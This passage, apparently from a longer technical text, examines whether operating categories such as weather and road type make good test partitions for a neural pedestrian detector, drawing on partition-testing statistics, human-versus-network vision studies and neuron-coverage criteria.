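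A tester guided only by suspicion would put all 20 tests on low-contrast scenes, which gives the highest chance in the table of finding a failure. Chan and colleagues advise against this because a program usually has more than one fault, and tests from a single cell can't reveal faults whose failures are all in other cells. For example, the detector might also miss children who are partly behind parked cars, even when they contrast strongly with the background.

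Gutjahr (1999) makes a stronger case for partitions by treating the failure rates as uncertain. Suppose that one of four equally common cells fails 40 per cent of the time and the others never fail, but the tester does not know which cell is which. To the tester, every cell has an expected failure rate of 10 per cent. One test from each cell finds a failure with probability 40 per cent, while four random tests find at least one with probability 34 per cent. A partition can therefore help even when the expected rates are equal. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also disputes some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing. But the actual rates still have to differ, and in the operating cells of the pedestrian example they do not.

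### Estimating how often the detector fails

A manufacturer also has to know how often the detector will fail on the road. Hamlet and Taylor insist on separating this from the search for failures, since strange inputs are good for provoking failures but provide little information about ordinary use. They calculate that a program has to pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from operation before a tester can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 cells supports high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however the tester chose the cells.

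Tests that don't follow operation can also give the wrong average. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a system that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94 per cent. A colleague uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 per cent. Neither has made a mistake in running the tests, but Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is

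(4/7) × 95 + (3/7) × 85 = 90.7 per cent.

Either tester could have obtained this figure by working out the accuracy for each animal and weighting it by the animal's share.

The pedestrian detector needs the same correction. With ten tests on each side of the contrast split, the testers can expect about three failures in 20 tests, a raw failure rate of 15 per cent, when the true rate is just under 2 per cent. To correct for the oversampling of low-contrast scenes, they multiply the failure rate observed in each cell by wᵢ and add up the results. With three failures among the low-contrast scenes and none among the others, the estimate is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 per cent. This is close to the true rate, but a single failure among the high-contrast scenes would have raised it to 11 per cent, so 20 tests are far too few to measure the failure rate, even though they can be enough to find a failure.

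The variance of the estimate describes how widely it would scatter if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times. For a weighted estimate it is

Σ wᵢ² × θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) / nᵢ

Doubling the number of tests in every cell halves the variance, so the variance multiplied by n can be used to compare partitions for any test budget. With proportional allocation, this product is Σ wᵢθᵢ(1 − θᵢ). For the four operating cells, it is 0.01975 × 0.98025 = 0.0194, the same as for random sampling. For the contrast split, it is 0.0152.

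The best allocation makes nᵢ proportional to wᵢ × √(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)), so a cell gets more tests if it is common or if its results are hard to predict. In the example, about a quarter of the tests go to the low-contrast scenes and the figure falls to 0.0081. Reaching a standard error (the square root of the variance) of half a percentage point takes about 775 tests with the operating cells, 610 with the contrast split and proportional allocation, and 324 with the best allocation. The best allocation is also good at finding failures, since it puts roughly 5 of every 20 tests in the low-contrast scenes, and those 5 have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one.

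The best allocation depends on the failure rates that the testers are trying to measure, so they would need a small trial run to estimate those rates roughly. Some failures also matter more than others. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Tsoukalas and colleagues for the case in which no test fails: to limit the expected cost of failures, testers should give each cell tests in proportion to its operational share times the cost of a failure there.

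### Putting probabilities on an ontology

All these corrections need the shares wᵢ. Chen and colleagues doubt that testers can get them, because nobody has usage figures for a new product, different customers use the same product differently, and usage changes over time. For finding faults, they prefer to treat all inputs as equally likely. This doesn't work for camera images, because nearly all possible images are noise.

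In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed obtaining the shares from an ontology of the ODD by giving each class a probability of occurring in operation. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology. If a third of German dogs are black, for example, a photograph from the dogs-and-cats collection shows a black dog with probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. The tester draws classes at random according to these probabilities and finds or makes an image for each. Combinatorial testing, by contrast, would include about as many black dogs as yellowish ones.

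It is infeasible to write down a probability for every class in a realistic ODD. The usual shortcut is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from each attribute to the attributes that depend on it. Each attribute has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes that point to it. Wiesbrock considers these tables unmanageable for an ODD because adding or merging a few values means revising many of them. He instead asks the modeller for marginal distributions, which give the probabilities of one attribute's values regardless of the other attributes, such as how often it is foggy or how often it is night.

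Marginal distributions don't determine how often conditions occur together. If it is night 40 per cent of the time and foggy 10 per cent of the time, foggy nights could make up anything from 0 to 10 per cent of the total. The modeller therefore also describes how one attribute depends on another, as a function where possible. From this, Wiesbrock's algorithms compute a complete Bayesian network. They use couplings, which are joint distributions that agree with the given marginals, and optimal transport, which assigns a penalty to each combination of values and chooses the coupling with the lowest total penalty. When the modeller changes a range of values, the algorithms recompute the network's tables.

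Developers can also use the model to decide when to stop testing. Wiesbrock treats each test as a draw that fails with some unknown probability, so standard statistics can give the number of tests needed to show, at a chosen confidence level, that this probability is below the target. Developers can also use the model to reweight old test results or check whether their training data are balanced. The accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the probabilities people enter.

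### A property that the ontology does not name

The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the ontology. Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, the modeller stops dividing when the failure rate is even within each class. Where the modeller can't apply this rule systematically, Wiesbrock recommends making the model as fine as possible.

An ontology with weather and time of day but not contrast meets this condition too early. Any two random samples of wet night scenes have the same expected failure rate, 1.975 per cent, so the testers have no reason to split the class. If they split it anyway, say into drizzle and heavy rain, both parts will still fail at that rate, as long as contrast is spread evenly over them. However many such splits they make, the chance of finding a failure with 20 tests stays at 33 per cent.

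Testers can't detect the problem from the test results either. Among wet night scenes, 5 per cent are hard and the rest are easy. If every scene in another class carried the same 1.975 per cent risk, the number of failures in a random sample would follow exactly the same distribution for both classes. In Cheng and Yan's scheme for refining categories, one miss among many passes is enough to call a class into question, but Wiesbrock's hypothesis allows for occasional misses in every class, so a miss is no longer a reason to refine the class.

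The estimate of the overall failure rate is still correct if the images within each class are a fair sample of those the detector will process in use. The weights can't correct for an imbalance in a property that the ontology leaves out. If a test track supplies only high-contrast scenes, the measured failure rate will be 0.5 per cent in every class, and so will the weighted average. If dark coats come into fashion and the share of low-contrast scenes rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the true failure rate will rise to 4.9 per cent, even though the weather and the length of the night have not changed.

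"Night" is a poor stand-in for "low contrast", even though the two are probably somewhat related on real roads. Suppose that day and night are equally common and that nine in ten low-contrast scenes occur at night. Night scenes then fail at 3.2 per cent and day scenes at 0.8 per cent. Ten tests from each still have only a 33 per cent chance of finding a failure, because most night scenes are easy. Running 20 tests at night raises the chance to only 47 per cent, while ten tests on each side of the contrast split raise it to 97 per cent. To get that benefit, the testers would have to sort the images by contrast, which they would do only if they already suspected that contrast matters.

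## Evidence that networks group inputs differently from people

The link between contrast and the pedestrian detector's errors is an assumption made for the example. To learn how real networks group images, researchers give the same pictures to networks and to people and compare the answers. A network may separate images that people would group together, or treat images as identical when no person would confuse them. Most of the experiments used photographs of single objects, often from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

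### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the shape suggests one object and the surface texture suggests another. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and car. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 combinations, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

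Four networks classified the same pictures. All were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Geirhos and colleagues left out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The human participants had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16. People classified the cat with elephant skin as a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent.

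Networks' reliance on texture seems to come from their training images. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning what whole objects look like. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results, the network's shape bias was 81 per cent. The same architecture can therefore group the same pictures in quite different ways, depending on what it was trained on.

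In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) dispute how well the test measures this. They found that people often can't recognise the textures in these pictures. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. They also object to the formula, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The list of permitted answers also affects the result. When CNNs could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in an average of 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent, which would give a shape bias of 16 per cent. With a restricted list, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent, which would give a shape bias of 40 per cent.

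*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes another weakness. Removing the misleading texture from the background, leaving it only inside the object's outline, raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which reports a training method that makes a network favour shape more, cautions that preferring one cue when two conflict doesn't prove that the network relies on it strictly.

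In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in images, rather than making these cues conflict, and compared how well people and networks performed. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods can greatly reduce this reliance. The pattern also varied by field. Models for everyday photographs favoured shape, those for medical images emphasised colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

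So the original claim about texture no longer stands as Geirhos and colleagues stated it. But a local shape, such as the curve of an ear, is not the whole outline of a cat, and nobody has shown that ordinary CNNs group pictures as people do. Researchers have been testing texture against shape for eight years and still disagree about what the networks use. A tester who wants to name the features a pedestrian detector uses can expect similar difficulty.

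Newer models have also moved towards shape in several experiments. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image network. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which can also produce images, lean much more towards shape than traditional CNNs, although the results vary strongly between objects. Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt, and their preference can change with the prompt. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), these models usually behave much the same under a neutral prompt as under one that asks for shape, but a different prompt can steer them towards texture with little loss of accuracy. A partition based on the features of such a model would have to specify the prompt as well as the weights.

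### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see both cues in a cue-conflict picture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns invisible to people. They started from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Many researchers had regarded these as accidents of training or of high-dimensional spaces.

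Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero by some margin, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible change to each image within a fixed limit.

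For example, a faint pattern spread over many pixels might have an average of 0.3. If the adversary can shift f by 0.5 in either direction without anyone noticing, the worst-case average is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The pattern then helps a network classify ordinary photographs but misleads it on altered ones. Ordinary training favors using the pattern because the training procedure doesn't depend on whether people can see it.

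To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They gave each image a new label at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it under the new label. Finally, they trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

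On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original images and 10 per cent for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 per cent after training on the altered set and 96.6 per cent after training on the original. In a harder variant, all images in a class were given the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned only what people can see would then misclassify nearly every ordinary photograph, but the network trained on this variant still classified 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

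Ilyas and colleagues mention some of the experiment's limits. They cite Goh, who found that traces of visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version, and Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit predictive features. "Invisible" is also too strong for some cases. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that in one experiment, people guessing which label a computer would assign did well above chance on most of the adversarial images. The explanation is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes in its title that the cause is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units.

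The new networks learned something useful from changes too small for people to notice, whatever the cause of adversarial examples in general. No operating category would describe such patterns. It's less clear how much they matter in traffic, since by definition they help on ordinary images. The networks might make mistakes if a new lens or a different image compression altered these patterns while the road, weather and light stayed the same, but Ilyas and colleagues did not test that.

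### Subgroups that nobody labelled

The best evidence about failures on ordinary inputs comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. The X-ray collection contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

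He then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.87. An AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. When the network reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90 per cent of the time for images with a drain and 60 per cent of the time for those without.

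This is an instance of shortcut learning. The network learned to rely on the drain, which often appears with a collapsed lung in the dataset because doctors insert it after the diagnosis. About 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients whose treatment had already begun. The patients who most needed a diagnosis were in the smaller group without drains, which was harder to classify. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups and the average score hides poor results on some of them.

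They found gaps elsewhere too. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of 81 fractures of an uncommon type. These gaps are weaker evidence that networks differ from people, because subtle fractures are presumably hard for doctors as well. The chest drain is stronger evidence, because a radiologist who saw it would know that it was a treatment and would still look at the lung.

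A pedestrian detector could come to depend on zebra crossings in the same way. Dividing the images by weather and time of day would not expose this if crossings were equally common in every cell. The problem persists in medicine. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) says that clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata (the recorded details about each image) that developers can most easily get. Weather and time of day are similarly easy for a car manufacturer to get.

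The drain is easy to see once someone thinks to look for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subgroups automatically, with mixed success, but a specialist made their main discovery by looking at the model's mistakes.

### Different images, the same activations

A network can also fail to separate images that look entirely different to people. *MAME*, a study of human and machine vision, defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Software testers define equivalence classes in almost the same way. The classic metamers are pairs of lights that look the same colour to people but have different mixtures of wavelengths.

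Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They ran a natural photograph, for example of a dog, through a network and recorded its activation vector h at a chosen layer. They then ran an image of random noise through the same network and measured the distance between its activation vector at that layer and h. An algorithm calculated how a small change in each pixel of the noise image would affect this distance, and changed all the pixels slightly to reduce it. It repeated this many times, without changing the network's weights, until the two vectors nearly matched.

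The finished image and the photograph belong to the same equivalence class for the rest of the network, because the later layers receive only the activation vector. In practice the match is only approximate, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched the original far better than random pairs of natural images match each other, and the network gave both the same class label.

Participants sorted metamers generated from ten object-recognition networks into 16 categories. Five of the networks had been trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. Metamers from the early layers usually looked like the original photograph. People recognised fewer of them as the layers got later, and at the last layers they did little better than chance, which is about 6 per cent with 16 categories. Many of the images from the last layers looked like noise. Speech networks gave a similar result. People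 could no longer identify the spoken word in sounds that the network treated as equivalent to clear speech.

People found metamers just as hard to recognise when they came from networks with self-supervised training, which uses no class labels, or from networks trained on the stylised images of Geirhos and colleagues. A network can therefore rely more on shape, as people do, and still ignore differences that are obvious to people. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give the right answer for images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise. But for every network that Feather and colleagues tested, people still recognised metamers from the last layers less well than ordinary photographs.

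Other networks couldn't recognise most of the late-layer metamers of a standard network either. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. This suggests that equivalence classes a tester takes from one network may not apply to its successor. Each person might also have metamers peculiar to them, but nobody can check this, because making metamers requires full access to the system. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the difference, since some changes to training and architecture made the metamers easier to recognise.

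Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had found the same kind of mismatch without starting from noise. They built a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, from which the image can be reconstructed exactly. The network chooses its answer using only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each ImageNet class.

The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network assigned it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. Almost any image content could therefore be paired with any of the network's answers. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent of VGG-19, a standard network. An approximate version of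 the attack also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that, unlike this one, loses information.

Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and attribute it to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to find enough information to predict the label, but not to use all the information that bears on the label. They illustrate the effect with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. A network learned to tell the spheres apart with 100 per cent accuracy, yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

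Training against small alterations can even make this worse. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the network's answer. This is compatible with the benefit that Feather and colleagues found, because they started from noise, while Jacobsen looked for harmful changes within a small distance of an image. A detector trained to ignore small changes could in principle learn to ignore a distant pedestrian, because she occupies few pixels.

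How much these results matter on the road is uncertain. A camera will never record most of these metamers, because they look like noise or like one photograph blended into another. The experiments show that a network's equivalence classes extend far beyond the inputs people would group together, but they do not measure how often two ordinary street scenes with different contents produce the same activations.

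Metamers also show that a network can treat two inputs the same and be right about only one. If an image contains a pedestrian and its metamer doesn't, a detector that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one of them. A tester who knew the network's own classes exactly would therefore still need a description of the right answers. Weyuker and Ostrand used such a description when they intersected the program's grouping of inputs with the specification's.

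### Closed and open contours

Researchers can also misjudge which features a network uses by assuming that it solves a task as they would. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) drew images in which three to nine straight segments formed either a closed figure or an open line, surrounded by shorter distracting lines. People are thought to follow the line as a whole to see whether it closes. Funke and colleagues expected the task to be hard for networks, which supposedly process mainly local information.

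People got 88 per cent right, and a ResNet-50 with extra training on the task got 99.95 per cent. The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations of the images without further training. It did well on some, including curved lines and figures with more corners, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. Its high score on the original images therefore did not show that it had learned what a closed line is.

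They also trained a network called BagNet, which combines evidence from patches of only 33 by 33 pixels, so it can't follow a long line across a 256 by 256 image. It still reached nearly 90 per cent. The distracting lines in the training images were all at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a loose end usually belonged to an open figure. The task's designers had meant it to require global information and had overlooked this local solution.

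Unlike BagNet, ResNet-50 appears not to have used the loose ends. When Funke and colleagues added distracting lines with shorter segments, BagNet failed but ResNet-50 continued to do well. They had shown that the task doesn't require following the line, but they still didn't know how ResNet-50 solved it. Similarly, the pedestrian detector's high accuracy on occluded pedestrians doesn't show that it has a feature for occlusion, and finding a simple cue that would produce the same accuracy doesn't show that the detector uses that cue.

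### Human and network dimensions side by side

Each of these experiments tests for a particular mismatch. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) more broadly compares the properties that make two objects similar for a person and for a network. It uses 4.7 million human answers to a task in which a person sees pictures of three objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds, and picks the odd one out.

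They simulated the same task for the network, VGG-16, with 24,102 images. For each set of three images, they calculated the dot product of each pair's activation vectors at the second-to-last layer. They treated the pair with the largest product as the most similar and the third image as the odd one out. From 20 million such choices, they derived a short list of dimensions that predict the network's answers, and did the same for the human answers. Each object has a score of zero or more on every dimension, and most of its scores are close to zero.

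The method produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, without knowing which came from people and which from the network, judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (such as round or green), mainly semantic (such as related to food), or a mixture. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones played a larger part for the network. The similarities between objects for people correlated moderately with those for the network, at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best-matching pairs of dimensions reached a correlation of 0.80, and the other pairs matched less closely.

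Even dimensions that seemed to match differed. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, but it also had high values for cages and mesh, and low values for some images of animals. A tester who labelled it "animal" after looking at the top few images would have been wrong about the rest. Mahner and colleagues also found that people and the network often made the same choice using different dimensions, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that they group inputs in the same way.

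Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well networks matched human similarity judgements. Training data and the training objective mattered much more. This fits with Mahner and colleagues' finding that CLIP, a network trained to match images with written descriptions, also leaned towards visual properties, but less than the other networks did.

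In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later tried to make networks judge similarity more as people do. They adjusted one large network to imitate human odd-one-out choices, used it to generate similarity judgements for ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks on those judgements. They also collected new human judgements at three levels of abstraction to see where the networks had differed from people and whether the training helped.

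| Type of comparison | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a class | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On broad categories, the worst network was barely better than random choice, which would give 33 per cent. In one network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, which share their colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, the lizards moved closer to other animals. The networks could exceed the agreement among people because the test compared them with the majority answer, which individual people don't always give.

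The training also made the networks more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons where they had to learn new classes from a single example of each. On a set of natural photographs chosen because networks often misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers later tested two large Google models that handle both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did as well as or slightly better than the better image networks before the extra training, but clearly worse than the networks after it. Broad training on text and images was not enough to produce a human grouping, but a relatively modest amount of training aimed at producing one came much closer.

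### What follows for weather and road type

These experiments show that a category obvious to people need not correspond to anything a network uses. None of them sorted street scenes by weather or road type and compared the result with where a detector failed, so they leave open whether a particular operating category corresponds to something a network uses.

Weather and time of day may work better as test categories than the texture experiments suggest. Fog, rain and darkness change contrast, colour and sharpness across the whole image, and networks can be very sensitive to such changes, as the drop after a change in line colour showed. Road type may work less well. The difference between a country road and a city street lies partly in law and use, and Mahner and colleagues found that such non-visual properties matter less to networks than to people. This is a guess based on results from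 photographs of single objects, and a detector trained on traffic might well learn something about road types from the buildings and markings.

In the comparison, networks agreed best with people at class boundaries, and many of these networks had learned from class labels. A pedestrian detector, however, learns from labels that mark pedestrians. Unless its makers also train it to recognise the weather, its training does not directly reward it for separating rain from snow, and it will do so only if that helps it find people.

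A partition by weather can also be effective when a network groups inputs differently from people, because its effectiveness depends on how the failure rate differs between cells, as the arithmetic of partition testing showed. If a network fails far more often in snow, "snow" is a useful test category even if no person would recognise how the network represents weather. The partition would be ineffective if the network failed equally often in all weather, even if it represented weather just as people do. Of the studies above, only that of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared error rates between subgroups of ordinary inputs, and there the important property was missing from the labels.

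To settle the question for a detector, testers would need its failure rates for each weather and road type, and for other properties of the same images, such as contrast, occlusion and distance.

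## Partitions based on which neurons are active

Testers have to think of properties such as weather, contrast or occlusion before they can compare failure rates across them. In 2017, researchers began to take test items from the network's neurons instead, so that testers don't have to guess which image properties matter. They borrowed the idea from code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes.

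### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, defined neuron coverage as the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. A neuron counts as active for an input x if its output exceeds a threshold t. For a test set T and a network with the set of neurons N,

NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n and the bars count the members of a set. The formula as printed has "for all x", but in their experiments one input is enough.

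Suppose the pedestrian detector had only four neurons and the threshold were 0.5. Three test images might give these outputs:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale jacket, dark road | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 and 3 |
| Dark coat, dark road | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 and 3 |
| Grey coat, concrete wall | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 and 4 |

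The first image alone scores 50 per cent, the first two 75 per cent, and all three 100 per cent.

The four items overlap, since all three images activate neuron 3, so they are not the cells of a partition. To get a partition, the tester has to record whether each neuron is on or off. Four neurons have 2^4 = 16 such patterns, and the three images cover only three of them, despite their perfect score. LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has 268 neurons and so up to 2^268 patterns, or about 5 × 10^80.

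Pei and colleagues showed that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage. They ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed every line of code, but with an activation threshold of 0.75 they never activated more than 34 per cent of the neurons. In the three ImageNet networks, they activated at most 1.5 per cent.

In LeNet-5, an image of a digit activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. The active neurons therefore reflect how the network groups its inputs, although even images of different digits share more than half of them.

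The DeepXplore tool uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It starts with an image on which several networks agree and changes it in small steps. The changes lower one network's confidence in the agreed answer, maintain the others' confidence, and raise the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. If the networks then give different answers, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The tool found thousands of such disagreements.

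Coverage contributed less to this than one might expect. In three experiments with 2,000 digits each, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues still count this as a gain. They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because one error can produce many nearly identical images, and they report that the images became more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the original image. An increase on this measure means that the tool altered the images more, which doesn't show that it found more kinds of error.

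### The assumption in DeepTest

In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that all inputs with similar neuron coverage belong to the same equivalence class.

Taken literally, this puts all three images in the table into one class, because each activates two of the four neurons, even though the detector finds the pale jacket and misses the dark coat. Sorting images by the number of active neurons gives at most five classes for this network, and the class with two active neurons contains 6 of the 16 possible on/off patterns. The word "similar" also doesn't define a class, because if 50 per cent is similar to 52, and 52 to 54, the tester can go on until every image is in the same class. Tian and colleagues may have meant that the same neurons are active, since their search keeps an altered image only if it activates new ones. But that would again give an enormous number of classes,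 one for each on/off pattern.

The evidence comes from three networks that had done well in a public competition for self-driving software. For each image, the study compared neuron coverage with the steering angle the network produced. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three results were statistically significant, but for Chauffeur and Rambo, coverage accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of steering angles. Even Epoch's result shows only that the network tends to steer further to one side as coverage rises. Images with the same coverage could still get quite different angles, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the angles were right.

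The DeepTest experiments are more informative about operating conditions. Tian and colleagues altered 1,000 images to imitate changes in lighting, focus and camera position. Brightening an image raised its neuron coverage by a median of 269 per cent in Epoch and 67 per cent in one part of Chauffeur, but by only 14 per cent in one part of Rambo. Lighting, which any list of operating categories would include, therefore affects which neurons are active, though how much depends on the network. These results do not show whether it also affects the failure rate.

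### Dividing each neuron's range

A single threshold can treat outputs of 0.51 and 5 alike. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer measures. One of these, k-multisection neuron coverage, takes the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data and divides it into k equal sections. Coverage is the fraction of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach.

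A neuron's output can also fall outside the range seen in training. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training value and one above its highest. Neuron boundary coverage is the fraction of these regions, across all neurons, that the tests reach. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions.

For the 268 neurons of LeNet-5, these criteria give the following numbers. Those in the last column are upper limits, since a network can't produce every combination of outputs.

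| Criterion | Items to cover | Cells per neuron | Cells for all neurons combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 268 | 2 | 5 × 10^80 |
| Strong neuron activation | 268 | 2 | 5 × 10^80 |
| Neuron boundary | 536 | 3 | 7 × 10^127 |
| Multisection, k = 1,000 | 268,000 | 1,000 | 10^804 |

An image produces one output per neuron, so it can reach at most one section of each neuron's range. With k = 10,000 sections per neuron, 5,000 images can cover at most 50 per cent of the sections, no matter which images are used. Ma and colleagues report 22.8 per cent for 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50, a figure that means little without the size of the test set.

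One of Ma and colleagues' measures defines a true partition. For each layer, the tester notes which k neurons have the highest outputs, and the list for all layers is the image's top-k pattern. Apart from ties, every image has exactly one pattern, and images with the same pattern form a cell. With k = 1, 10,000 digits fell into 76 cells in the smallest network they used and 1,136 in LeNet-5. But 5,000 ImageNet photographs fell into 4,999 cells in both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, for every k they tried, so the two photographs that shared a cell may be duplicates.

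Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage that patterns of active neurons can distinguish inputs. This is a serious problem for equivalence partitioning, because if a cell contains only one photograph, a test of that photograph cannot stand in for tests of others.

### Criteria modelled on aviation software

Guidance for the most critical aviation software uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program brakes when there is an obstacle ahead and the speed is above 5 km/h, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

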